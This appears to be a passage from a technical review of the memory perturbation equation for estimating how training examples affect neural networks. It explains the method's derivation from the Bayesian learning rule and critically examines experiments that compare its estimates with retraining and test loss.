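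Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. A distribution belongs to an exponential family if its logarithm is φ·T(θ) plus a constant, where T(θ) is a fixed list of functions of θ and φ is a list of numbers called natural parameters. For the coin, T(θ) is (log θ, log(1 − θ)) and the posterior has φ = (7, 3). Each head contributed (1, 0) to φ and each tail contributed (0, 1), so removing a tail gives (7, 3) − (0, 1) = (7, 2).

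Statisticians call a model conjugate if its prior and all its likelihoods have this form with the same T. For such a model, removing any set M of examples gives

φ without M = φ − (sum of φⱼ for all j in M),

where φⱼ is example j's contribution. The result is exact however large the set is. Only the natural parameters add up in this way, though. Removing one tail raises the mean of θ by 0.061, while removing all three raises it by 0.222, which is more than three times as much.

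Linear regression is also conjugate if the noise is Gaussian. For the line y = θx with noise variance 1 and a flat prior, the point (x, y) contributes (xy, −½x²), with T(θ) = (θ, θ²). A Gaussian with mean m and precision S (the inverse of its variance) has natural parameters (Sm, −½S). The four points used earlier give (46, −15), so S = 30 and m = 1.533. Removing (4,8) subtracts (32, −8) and leaves (14, −7), so S = 14 and m = 1, which is the slope of the line through the other three points.

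Nickl and colleagues prove that the subtraction reproduces Cook's deletion formula for any number of inputs. The term H − xᵢ² appears in that formula because the precision changes along with the mean.

### The Bayesian learning rule

A neural network isn't conjugate, so its exact posterior has no such simple form. In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) approximate the posterior with a distribution q from an exponential family, such as a Gaussian. They choose the q that minimises

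(average of L(θ) when θ is drawn from q) − (entropy of q).

The first term favours parameters with low training loss. Entropy measures how spread out q is, so the second term stops q from collapsing to a single point. If q could be any distribution and the loss were the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, the minimising q would be the exact posterior.

The method finds q by following natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step treats a shift of 1 in the mean of a Gaussian as the same distance whatever the standard deviation. But the shift hardly changes the distribution if the standard deviation is 100, and leaves almost no overlap with the original distribution if it is 0.01. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the distribution changes with its parameters. In an exponential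 family, this product equals the ordinary gradient with respect to the average of T(θ) under q, so there is no need to invert the matrix.

The resulting update is the Bayesian learning rule:

φ ← (1 − ρ)φ − ρ × (sum of g̃ⱼ(φ) over all j).

Here ρ is the learning rate and g̃ⱼ(φ) is the natural gradient of example j's average loss under q. The sum also includes a term for the prior, which corresponds to a penalty on large parameters.

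The coin example shows how this relates to Bayes' rule. The loss for a head is −log θ, and its natural gradient is (−1, 0) for any q. For a tail, the natural gradient is (0, −1). One step with ρ = 1 therefore reaches the exact posterior, (7, 3), from any starting point. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) describes Bayes' rule for conjugate models as an addition of natural gradients. In other models, the natural gradients depend on q, so reaching a solution takes many steps.

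When q is a Gaussian with mean m and precision matrix S, the rule becomes

S ← (1 − ρ)S + ρ × (average Hessian of L under q)

m ← m − ρS⁻¹ × (average gradient of L under q).

This algorithm is called variational online Newton. The precision is a running average of the curvature, so the distribution is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where the loss is flat.

Khan and Rue derive several optimisers by simplifying these two lines. Evaluating the gradient and Hessian at the mean, instead of averaging them over q, and setting ρ = 1 gives Newton's method. Fixing the precision at the identity matrix gives gradient descent, and estimating its gradient from a small random batch of examples gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, the usual choice for large networks, requires more simplification. It keeps one scaling number per parameter, uses squared gradients in place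 of second derivatives, and divides by the square root of their running average. Khan and Rue do not claim that these derivations explain why the algorithms work well.

### From the learning rule to the MPE

Each step of the learning rule is itself an application of Bayes' rule to a conjugate model. Exponentiating both sides of the update gives

new q ∝ (old q)^(1−ρ) × prior^ρ × (product of exp(−ρg̃ⱼ·T(θ)) over all examples).

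The first two factors together act as a prior. Every example then contributes a factor that acts as a likelihood, with natural parameters −ρg̃ⱼ. As with the coin, dividing out the factors for a set M removes its examples:

φ̂ without M − φ = ρ × (sum of g̃ⱼ(φ) for all j in M).

This is the memory perturbation equation (MPE), where the hat marks an estimate. During training, example j moves the natural parameters by −ρg̃ⱼ, and the MPE estimates the effect of removing it by reversing that step. To lower an example's weight by ε instead of removing it, one multiplies its natural gradient by ε.

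For conjugate models with ρ = 1, the MPE is exact because no natural gradient depends on φ. For a neural network, it is approximate. Removing the set M changes q, which changes the natural gradients of the remaining examples, but the MPE holds those gradients at their values from before the removal.

The MPE also leaves out earlier training steps. With ρ = 0.1, φ contains the example's latest natural gradient with weight 0.1, the one before with weight 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. Over a long run these weights add up to 1, but the MPE with ρ = 0.1 removes only the latest contribution. Nickl and colleagues often set ρ = 1, which they justify by the conjugate case. This removes the right total if the example's natural gradient has barely changed over recent steps, which is plausible late in training but much less so while the model is still changing quickly.

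"Memory" refers to the examples with the largest natural gradients. Nickl and colleagues expect a few of these to account for most of the model's sensitivity. They think these examples characterise what the model remembers, because perturbing them can make it forget essential knowledge. They compare these examples to support vectors, the few training points that fix the boundary of a support vector machine. The equation doesn't guarantee that a few examples will dominate, since the natural gradients could all be about the same size, so this has to be tested.

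### Recovering the influence function

The Laplace approximation turns an ordinary trained model into a posterior. It places a Gaussian at the trained parameters θ and uses the Hessian H of the training loss as its precision. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of example i's loss at θ. Evaluated at that point, the example's natural gradient is

g̃ᵢ = (gᵢ − Hᵢθ, ½Hᵢ).

If its weight falls by ε, the MPE changes the precision to H − εHᵢ and the first natural parameter to Hθ + ε(gᵢ − Hᵢθ). Solving for the new mean gives

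new mean − θ = ε(H − εHᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ.

For very small ε, the rate of change is H⁻¹gᵢ, which is the influence function. Setting ε = 1 gives (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ, the estimate for full removal. This estimate is exact for linear regression, where the influence function gives only 1 − v times the true change.

In their neural-network experiments, however, Nickl and colleagues keep the precision unchanged, because otherwise every example would need its own matrix inverse. This turns the estimate for full removal back into H⁻¹gᵢ, so the MPE as people apply it to trained networks again gives far too small an estimate for points like (4,8). Dividing by 1 − h, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do, restores the missing correction with little computation.

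### Which measure goes with which optimiser

Nickl and colleagues derive a sensitivity measure for each optimiser by simplifying the MPE the same way Khan and Rue simplify the learning rule. Each measure is the optimiser's step for one example, with its sign reversed and the learning rate removed.

| Optimiser | What it multiplies the gradient by | Measure for example i |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | Inverse Hessian | H⁻¹gᵢ |
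| Online Newton | Inverse of a running average of the Hessian | S⁻¹gᵢ |
| Variational online Newton, one variance per parameter | Inverse of a running average of the Hessian's diagonal, s | gᵢ/s |
| RMSprop, Adam | Inverse square root of a running average of squared gradients, r | gᵢ/√r |
| SGD | Nothing | gᵢ |

The choice of measure can change which example looks most important. A model might have two parameters, with loss curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Example A has gradient (10, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 1). A scores 10 and B scores 1 by the SGD measure, but A scores 0.1 and B scores 1 by Newton's measure. If r equals the curvature, both score 1 by Adam's measure.

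SGD cannot provide a better sensitivity measure because its posterior has a fixed covariance, so the measure treats the model as equally uncertain in every direction. Khan and Rue point out that the optimiser provides no information about what the covariance should be.

Adam stores a scaling number for each parameter, but this number can be a poor guide to uncertainty because Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the square of their average is 0, while the average of their squares is 9. The gradients cancel more as the batch grows, so Nickl and colleagues don't expect Adam's measure to work well with large batches.

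Variational online Newton produces its own estimate of the curvature. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called IVON that needs no second derivatives. At each step, IVON draws parameters from q at random and computes the gradient there. For each parameter, it multiplies the gradient by the parameter's displacement from the mean and divides by the variance. If the gradient at displacement z is g + hz, the average of (g + hz)z/σ² over random displacements is h, the curvature. The estimate from a single draw is very noisy, so IVON keeps a running average and adds a term that keeps the result positive.

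Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million parameters from scratch. It reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in almost the same running time. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Training a fairly large network can therefore also produce a posterior variance with little extra running time.

### Does the measure have to match?

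Nickl and colleagues argue that using the optimiser's own scaling is generally more appropriate, and later work on other attribution methods supports them. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained all their models with AdamW. They removed an example from a single training step, replayed the remaining steps and measured the change in loss on a validation example. They compared these changes with two estimates, one that follows AdamW's updates and one that assumes SGD was used.

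The Spearman correlation for GPT-2 at the highest of three learning rates was 0.73 with the matching estimate and 0.37 with the SGD estimate. The correlations for a Llama model with about a billion parameters at the lowest learning rate were 0.67 and 0.33. Matching helped in all twelve combinations of model and learning rate, but sometimes not enough to be useful. For a small convolutional network at the highest learning rate, it raised the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090.

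Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, likewise found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.11 between contribution scores derived for SGD and examples' true contributions under Adam. The mismatch also affects data selection. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes an earlier method, LESS, that adds Adam's scaling to TracIn to choose fine-tuning data. For models trained with Adam, LESS consistently chose better data than the version built for SGD.

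These results support the principle more than the measure in the table. Deng and colleagues track how removing an example affects all later training steps, including Adam's momentum and scaling. An example helps determine the scaling that divides its own gradient, so removing it changes both, whereas the MPE measure for Adam changes only the gradient. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) has to compute Adam-adjusted gradients during training because they depend on the optimiser's state at the step that used the example.

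When the goal is to estimate the leave-one-out effect, the estimate does not always have to match the optimiser used in training. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single minimum, and SGD, Adam and Newton's method all reach it if they run for long enough. The leave-one-out effect is then the same for all three, and H⁻¹gᵢ is the right first-order estimate even for a model trained with SGD. The optimiser matters when training stops early or there are many minima, because it then helps determine the model's final parameters. Nickl and colleagues use a K-FAC approximation of the Hessian for networks trained with SGD when they compare their estimates with retraining. They warn that mixing methods takes care, since it requires building a separate, well-conditioned estimate of the curvature.

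### Error times variance

The change in the parameters says little about why an example matters. The reason becomes clearer in the change to the model's output for that example. Let fᵢ be the raw output for example i, and let σ be the function that turns it into a prediction, such as a probability. For squared error and cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is

gᵢ = ∇fᵢ × eᵢ, where eᵢ = σ(fᵢ) − yᵢ

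is the prediction error. If the output is roughly a straight line in the parameters, removing the example changes it by ∇fᵢ·(θ₋ᵢ − θ). Putting in H⁻¹gᵢ for the change in the parameters gives

change in output ≈ ∇fᵢᵀH⁻¹∇fᵢ × eᵢ = vᵢeᵢ.

Under the Laplace posterior, the parameters have covariance H⁻¹, so vᵢ is the variance of the linearized output. Sensitivity is therefore high where the model is both wrong and uncertain. The first-order estimate for linear regression has the same form, with leverage as vᵢ. With the SGD measure, the squared length of ∇fᵢ replaces vᵢ, so the score no longer reflects how much the rest of the data constrain the output.

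Multiplying the change in the raw output by the slope of σ gives the change in the predicted probability. Suppose a classifier gives an image a raw output of 2, or an 88% probability of "dog", and v is 0.5. If the label is "not dog", the error is 0.88, and removing the image raises the output by about 0.44 and the probability by about 0.046. If the label is "dog", the error is −0.12, and removing the image lowers the probability by about 0.006.

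*Memory Maps to Understand Models* (Tailor, 2023) proposes plotting the two factors against each other, with one dot per example. The plot extends the residual–leverage plot from regression and separates examples that score highly because of their error from those that score highly because of their uncertainty.

The product ve is least reliable for examples that a model has memorised. Suppose a point in a linear regression has leverage 0.99, and the line fitted to the other points misses it by 4. The line fitted to all the points then misses it by 0.04. If the point is removed, ve puts the change in the prediction at that point at about 0.04, but the actual change is 3.96.

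The estimate can also be too small for classifiers. For a two-class model, if H is the exact Gauss–Newton matrix of the training set, then v times the slope of σ cannot exceed 1, so ve cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the predicted probability of the example's own label. If a network has memorised a wrong label and now predicts it with 99% probability, the estimate can lower the raw output by at most 1.01, from 4.60 to 3.59, which still leaves a probability of 97%. Retraining without the example might reverse the prediction. The memorised example can still rank near the top, because a typical example that the model predicts with 99% probability has a much smaller v, but the size of the estimate would not show that the model would forget the label.

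For a group, the change in one example's output also depends on the errors of the other examples in the group:

change in output i ≈ sum of vᵢⱼeⱼ over the group, where vᵢⱼ = ∇fᵢᵀH⁻¹∇fⱼ.

The number vᵢⱼ is the covariance between the outputs for examples i and j. If a group is two copies of the same photograph, vᵢⱼ equals vᵢ, so removing both has twice the estimated effect of removing one. Nickl and colleagues also use a version that needs less computation because it keeps only vᵢeᵢ for each member. It avoids building a large matrix but ignores duplicates and near-duplicates, which are often the reason for removing a group.

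### Three approximations

vᵢeᵢ differs from what the MPE gives for a Gaussian posterior because of three approximations. The first is leaving the covariance unchanged, which caused the error for the point with leverage 0.99. This is faster, and it also avoids negative precisions, which no Gaussian can have. During training, S is a running average and may lag behind the current curvature. If S is 5 in some direction and the example's own curvature there is 8, subtracting it leaves a precision of −3. The learning rule has the same problem. *Variational Learning with Lie Group Exponential Families* (2026) notes that a step with a large learning rate can land outside the set of valid natural parameters.

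The second is treating the output as linear in the parameters. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this linearisation rises sharply as more data is removed, so it matters mostly for large groups of samples.

The MPE uses the average gradient under q, but in practice Nickl and colleagues compute the gradient at the mean of q or at a single random draw. Using the mean ignores how the gradient varies nearby, while a single draw is noisy. Averaging several draws reduces the noise but takes more computation. In linear regression, the straight-line approximation and the use of the mean introduce no error, so the estimate for (4,8) is wrong only because the covariance is left unchanged.

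### Losses with corners

Averaging over q also makes it possible to handle losses that have no derivative at some points. The support vector machine's loss, for example, is max(0, 1 − z), where z measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. This loss has a corner at z = 1, which Koh and Liang had to smooth by hand. Nickl and colleagues instead average the loss over q, which gives a smooth function, and differentiate that function with respect to the mean of q.

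Suppose an example has z = 1.1 at the mean parameters. The ordinary derivative there is 0, so an influence function assigns the example no effect, even though a slight change in the model could bring z below 1, where the derivative is nonzero. If z has a standard deviation of 0.2 under the posterior, there is a 31% chance that it is below 1, and the derivative of the average loss is −0.31. For an example with z = 2, the derivative is still practically 0. The width of the posterior determines how much to smooth the corner in the loss, so nobody has to choose the amount.

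The same idea extends to models whose parameters can take only two values. The method gives each parameter a probability of taking the first value and measures how that probability changes. Nickl and colleagues derive both extensions, but their experiments don't test either against retraining.

### Using it before training ends

Bae and colleagues found that incomplete training was one of the main reasons influence functions disagree with retraining. The MPE avoids this problem by comparing two versions of a single step. With Newton's method, a step using all the data moves the parameters by −H⁻¹∇L, and a step without example i moves them by about −H⁻¹(∇L − gᵢ). The leftover gradient ∇L cancels when one step is subtracted from the other, leaving H⁻¹gᵢ. A similar cancellation occurred when Bae and colleagues continued training twice, with and without the example.

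The formula is the same as for a converged model, but justifying it no longer requires the model to be at a minimum. IVON and similar optimisers already provide the variances at every step, so computing v and e takes little extra work. For a network trained with SGD, each computation of the scores would require another pass over the data to estimate the curvature, as well as a choice of damping strength.

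The MPE also indicates how to adapt TracIn to other optimisers. Garima and colleagues had suggested that these might need a different product from g_q·gᵢ, and for online Newton it becomes g_qᵀS⁻¹gᵢ.

A score computed halfway through training doesn't estimate an example's total effect on the model up to that point. An example that changed the model a lot early on may have almost no gradient later, because the model now fits it well. Its score is then close to zero unless v is very large, even if training without it from the start would have produced a quite different model by the same step.

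## Memory perturbation estimates compared with retraining and test loss

Nickl and colleagues tested the memory perturbation equation (MPE) by deleting training examples, retraining the network, and comparing the change in its predictions with the MPE estimate. They also combined the estimates for a whole training set to predict test loss, which doesn't require deleting examples and retraining. They report good agreement in both tests. However, the retraining stayed close to the original model, and in some of the test-loss experiments they chose one setting because it gave good predictions.

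### Removing one example at a time

For the removal test, Nickl and colleagues used SGD to train a different network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). They picked the examples to remove at random.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Examples removed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | 546,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
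| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet5 | 62,000 | 1,000 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 895,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 76.7% |

The amount that removing an example would change the network's prediction for that same example was estimated as the prediction error e times the prediction variance v times the slope of σ. The variance v was computed using a K-FAC approximation of the Hessian. A ten-class network has a separate change for each class, so the ten absolute values were summed to give one number per example.

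They present the results as scatter plots of estimated against true change, describe the correlation as good, and say that the estimates roughly preserve the ranking of the examples. Roughly preserving the ranking is a weaker claim than matching the size of the changes. They give no correlation coefficient, so the results are hard to compare with the coefficients that Basu and colleagues and Bae and colleagues reported for influence functions.

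Most of the removed examples had extremely small true effects, and a small fraction had most of the large ones. This supports the expectation that a few examples account for most of a model's sensitivity, though the equation doesn't guarantee this. In Nickl and colleagues' figures, some high-sensitivity images look ambiguous or mislabelled, while the low-sensitivity ones look typical of their class.

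Because the effects are so skewed, a scatter plot is harder to judge. With 100 images from CIFAR-10, the few with large effects can produce a clear upward trend even if the estimates barely predict the order of the rest. A rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it gives each near-zero effect as much weight as each large one. Reporting both, along with how many of the truly most sensitive images the estimate places near the top, would have been more informative than the plots alone.

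Choosing the examples at random makes this test harder than Koh and Liang's, which included only the images with the largest estimated effects. But it is also easier in one way, because Nickl and colleagues looked at the prediction for the removed example itself, where the effect is usually much larger than on a separate query like the one Koh and Liang used. Agreement on this test is therefore only weak evidence that the method can trace a prediction for a new image back to the training images that influenced it.

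The plots also don't show how much the variance contributes. An example that the network gets wrong has a large error e, and its prediction may well change more when it is removed. A ranking by error alone might therefore do fairly well, but Nickl and colleagues don't compare it with one that also uses the variance. The variance should matter most for memorised examples, whose errors are small because the network has fitted them individually.

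### Groups of 16 and 64

Nickl and colleagues ran the same kind of test on small groups of examples. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, they trained a network with about 10,000 parameters to tell 3s from 5s and removed 16 examples at a time. On MNIST, they used the larger network in the table and removed 64 at a time. The estimates again correlated well with the effects of retraining, though the evidence is also just a pair of scatter plots.

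The USPS test compares the full group estimate, which includes covariances, with a simpler one that keeps only each example's own variance. Both correlated well with the true changes, so ignoring the covariances made the estimate little worse here. The MNIST plot shows only the simpler estimate.

The result may not carry over to groups of near-duplicates, whose covariances are large. Sixty-four images are also only about 0.1% of MNIST, so the remaining data constrain the network almost as tightly as the full dataset does.

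### Retraining that starts from the trained network

In all these tests, retraining started from the parameters of the fully trained network. For the single-example removals, the learning rate started at the original run's final value (0.001 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.0001 for CIFAR-10) and decreased from there. The USPS retraining used a constant rate of 0.001, the same as the original run.

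With such small steps, the network probably settles into a nearby minimum of the loss computed without the deleted example. The test therefore checks whether v and e predict this local adjustment, which the theory behind the estimate describes. It does not check how the network would have turned out if it had never seen the example. Bae and colleagues found that the difference between these two outcomes, the warm-start gap, is often large.

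A warm start saved some computation here. Retraining took 200 or 300 passes over the data, compared with 300 or 500 for the original runs, so starting from scratch would have taken at most 1.7 times as long. The stronger reason for a warm start is that two runs from scratch differ in ways unrelated to the deleted example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a different estimate against models retrained with independent seeds. The correlation was close to zero for single runs and approached 90% only after averaging over hundreds of seeds.

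Test accuracy gives a rough idea of what the warm start may hide. A photograph left out when a network is trained from scratch is no different, for that network, from a test image. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 23.3% of the test images, so networks retrained from scratch should misclassify about 23 of the 100 removed photographs, although the original network got almost all of them right. If warm-started networks misclassify far fewer, they still retain most of what they learned from the removed photographs. Nickl and colleagues don't report how many the warm-started networks misclassify.

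Since ve can also be too small for memorised examples, the estimate and the warm-started network could agree closely while both understate how much the network would forget.

Nickl and colleagues measure the true change from the original network rather than from a copy trained for equally long with nothing removed, so their results include any effect of the extra training. This effect is probably small for the networks that had nearly stopped changing, but a control like Bae and colleagues' would have shown whether it is.

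### Turning sensitivities into an estimate of test loss

The same two numbers, v and e, also give an estimate of test loss. If f is the network's raw output for a training example, f + ve is the estimated output of a network trained without it. Replacing every output in this way and summing the losses gives the estimated leave-one-out loss:

leave-one-out loss ≈ ℓ₁(f₁ + v₁e₁) + … + ℓₙ(fₙ + vₙeₙ).

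Each term estimates the loss on an example that the network has not seen, so the average should be close to the test loss. The difference between this average and the training loss estimates the gap between test and training loss. This difference is a sum over examples, so it shows which ones account for the gap.

Suppose a two-class model has two training examples with label 1, both with v = 3. Its loss on an example with output f is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where e is the constant 2.718, not the prediction error.

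| | Confident example | Uncertain example |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probability of label 1 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| Prediction error | −0.119 | −0.450 |
| Estimated output after removal | 1.642 | −1.150 |
| Loss before | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| Estimated loss after removal | 0.177 | 1.425 |
| Rise in loss | 0.050 | 0.827 |

The uncertain example accounts for about 94% of the total rise in loss, although both examples have the same variance and its error is only 3.8 times as large. The error is squared because it determines both how far the output moves and how steeply the loss rises with that movement. To first order, an example's loss rises by ve², its self-influence, so the self-influence scores sum to an estimate of the generalisation gap. For these two examples, ve² is 0.043 and 0.608. Both values are too small because the loss gets steeper as the output falls.

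*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) gives some theoretical support for reading the gap this way. It proves that the average rise in loss from leaving out one example lies, in expectation, between the generalisation gaps for n and n − 1 training examples, assuming that more data doesn't raise the expected test loss or lower the expected training loss, and that the expected gap is never negative. The result concerns true leave-one-out effects averaged over possible training sets, so it doesn't show that an estimate from one trained network is accurate, or that each example's share of the estimated gap is correct.

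Statisticians have used similar shortcuts for simpler models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that Rahnama Rad and Maleki showed a single Newton step estimates the leave-one-out loss to within the statistical error of the true value. However, a Newton step on the remaining data uses the curvature without the deleted example, while Nickl and colleagues leave the curvature unchanged.

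The four points from the linear regression example show how much this can matter. The fitted line has a training loss of 3.73 and a true leave-one-out loss of 11.52. Replacing each output by f + ve gives an estimate of 7.14, so the estimated gap from the training loss is 3.41, while the true gap is 7.79. The point (4,8) accounts for 80% of the true gap but only 69% of the estimated one. The error would be much smaller if every point had low leverage, which is more likely with plenty of data or a strong penalty on large parameters.

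### Choosing the penalty on large parameters

Most training losses include a penalty of (δ/2)‖θ‖². If δ is too small, the model may overfit, and if it is too large, the model can't fit the data. The usual way to choose δ is to hold out some data and pick the value that gives the lowest loss on it. A good leave-one-out estimate would make this unnecessary, so all the data could be used for training.

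Nickl and colleagues trained 96 networks on MNIST with δ between 1 and 1,000, 96 on Fashion-MNIST with δ between 10 and 1,000, and 30 on CIFAR-10 over the same range as Fashion-MNIST. They trained each network from scratch and estimated its leave-one-out loss with a K-FAC variance. They describe the match between these estimates and test loss as almost perfect, again based on plots. The plotted curves are moving averages over three or five neighbouring values of δ, which hides some of the variation between networks.

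This experiment also departs from the advice to use the optimiser's own scaling. It used K-FAC for all three datasets, although the Fashion-MNIST networks were trained with Adam and the CIFAR-10 networks with AdamW. The good match suggests that a separate curvature estimate can work well at the end of training, whichever optimiser trained the network.

The result is useful for choosing δ, but it provides little information about individual examples because it compares only totals. In the two-example calculation, the total rise is 0.877. An estimate that assigned half of this rise to each example would predict the same gap but be badly wrong about which example was responsible.

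### Following test loss during training

Influence functions assume a trained model, so predicting test loss during training is a more distinctive test of the MPE. Nickl and colleagues trained with iBLR, the predecessor of IVON. iBLR keeps a curvature estimate for each parameter during training. They computed the leave-one-out loss at regular intervals and compared it with the test loss. The two matched well for LeNet5 on Fashion-MNIST, and they report similar results for two networks on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet-20.

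They then trained networks with SGD or AdamW and estimated the curvature separately at each checkpoint. Using the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores all interactions between parameters, worked very poorly. K-FAC, which keeps some of the interactions within a layer, worked better but not as well as iBLR.

A diagonal approximation of the Hessian can greatly underestimate the variance of an output. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along each of two parameters, and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.99. The diagonal approximation assigns curvature 1 to every direction, but the loss is nearly flat when one parameter rises and the other falls by the same amount. For an output with gradient (1, −1), the true variance is 200, while the diagonal approximation gives 2.

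This can't be the whole explanation, since iBLR's curvature estimate is diagonal too. But iBLR averages the curvature over many steps and measures it at randomly perturbed parameters. It also trains a different network. On CIFAR-10, the iBLR network reached 81.0% test accuracy, while the networks for the diagonal and K-FAC estimates reached 75.4% and 73.6%. The latter two networks probably overfitted more, which would leave a larger gap to predict. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the test accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points, so the difference is more likely due to the estimates themselves.

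The K-FAC estimate got worse when a network overfitted. Nickl and colleagues trained LeNet5 on Fashion-MNIST with AdamW until the test loss started rising, and the estimate diverged from the test loss. It still followed the direction of the change, so they suggest using it to detect overfitting and decide when to stop training. However, the estimated size of the gap between training and test loss is least reliable during overfitting, when people would most want to know it.

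They also tried the measure that uses Adam's scaling numbers, and expected it to work less well with large batches. The gap between the estimate and the test loss was indeed generally smaller with batches of 8 than with batches of 32.

### The initial curvature

iBLR needs a starting value h₀ for its curvature estimate. Nickl and colleagues chose it from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, picking a value for which the sensitivities predicted generalisation well. The chosen value was 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 for the small network on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the ResNet-20.

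This choice matters because the starting value, h₀, fades slowly. At each step, iBLR keeps 99.999% of its old curvature estimate and takes the remaining 0.001% from the new one. A hundred passes over Fashion-MNIST in batches of 256 take about 23,500 steps, after which h₀ still has 79% of the weight. The variance v is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature estimate, so v starts more than forty times larger with the smallest setting than with the largest.

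In the two-example calculation, reducing v from 3 to 0.3 shrinks the total rise in loss from 0.877 to 0.067, but the uncertain example still accounts for 94% of the rise. Changing h₀ can therefore bring the estimated gap close to the real one while hardly affecting which examples appear responsible for the gap.

The good match with test loss is therefore partly a result of fitting h₀. The agreement is still informative, particularly where the test loss changes direction, because one constant cannot produce the whole shape of a curve over training. But the match in level is weaker evidence than it looks, and someone with no held-out data would not know which h₀ to use. A stricter test would choose h₀ on one dataset and use it unchanged on others.

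### IVON on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues applied the same method at a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, once with IVON and once with AdamW. After 100 passes over the data, the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, 75% and 74.7%. The leave-one-out estimate from IVON closely followed the test loss throughout training. The AdamW estimate fell towards zero, so it was closer to the training loss.

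An estimate stays near the training loss when v is too small, because f + ve is then almost the same as f. The AdamW result may be partly due to how Shen and colleagues calculated its variance. For each parameter they used 1/(N(√h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples, h is AdamW's running average of squared gradients and δ is the weight decay. They trained with a weight decay of 0.1. If that is the δ in the formula, as their notation suggests, the variance cannot exceed 10/N. IVON's variance started at about 124/N.

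Shen and colleagues also tuned IVON, choosing an h₀ of 0.008 from 0.008, 0.01 and 0.05 to get a faithful estimate of generalisation while keeping test accuracy competitive. They describe no similar tuning for AdamW, and call its variance ad hoc. The comparison shows that IVON's variance can work well on a large dataset, but leaves open whether a well-tuned variance for AdamW would too.

The choice of h₀ also affects the network's accuracy. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached 92.7% accuracy with h₀ = 0.5 and 86.7% with 0.01, but did no better than guessing with 0.001. The value that gives the best sensitivity estimates may therefore not give the most accurate model. Shen and colleagues used 0.1 to predict the CIFAR-10 test loss of two larger networks, a ResNet-18 and a PreResNet-110. IVON's estimate was again more faithful than those from AdamW and SGD.

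There is much less evidence for individual images. Shen and colleagues ranked the ImageNet photographs labelled "great white shark" by the absolute value of ve. The low-scoring photographs mostly show an ordinary shark, while the high-scoring ones are unusual. In one, a woman's face is more prominent than the shark. The ranking looks sensible, but ranking by loss alone might give much the same result, and looking at the images doesn't show what would happen if they were removed from the training set.

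Shen and colleagues never removed an image and retrained the model. They report that 200 passes over ImageNet took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors, so removing 100 images one at a time and retraining for 100 passes each time would take around two months on the same machine. Warm-started retraining without each of a few dozen images, or without groups of high- and low-scoring images, would have taken much less computing.

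### Evidence from other groups

Several people, including Nickl, Möllenhoff and Khan, worked on both papers, so the ImageNet results are not an independent replication. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a test that removes examples, retrains, and compares the results with the MPE.

The closest independent evidence concerns the total gap. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested a 1976 formula that estimates this gap as Tr(H⁻¹C), where H is the Hessian of the average training loss, C is the average of ggᵀ over examples, and g is an example's gradient. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This trace equals the sum over examples of gᵀHₛ⁻¹g, where Hₛ is the Hessian of the summed loss. Each term is ve², so the sum is the first-order version of the gap that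 the MPE estimates.

They trained more than 5,000 networks, the largest with about 134 million parameters, using 12 architectures and four datasets. The formula correlated well with the actual gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that training hardly changes how its outputs depend on its parameters, and it behaves much like a linear model. The correlation disappeared outside this regime. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of networks that learn new features as they train.

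Naganuma and colleagues used the number of parameters per training example as a rough indicator of how close a network was to this regime. By that measure, the LeNet5 that Nickl and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST should be a difficult case, since it has only about one parameter per image, yet they report a good match. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Naganuma and colleagues compared gaps across many networks, whereas Nickl and colleagues followed one architecture as the penalty or the training time changed, which may be easier to predict. Nickl and colleagues also used f + ve in the loss instead of the first-order formula, and they had tuned h₀ for the curves during training.

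## Finding the classes a model is most sensitive to

Deleting every training image with one label removes far more data than deleting the groups of 16 and 64 images in the earlier tests. Fashion-MNIST, for example, has 6,000 shirts among its 60,000 training images. Nickl and colleagues report that sensitivities can still predict the effect of removing a whole class. There is less evidence for this than for single images, and their estimate ignores the joint effect of the images in a class. Other researchers have studied that effect, mostly with simpler models.

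### Why a class is harder than an example

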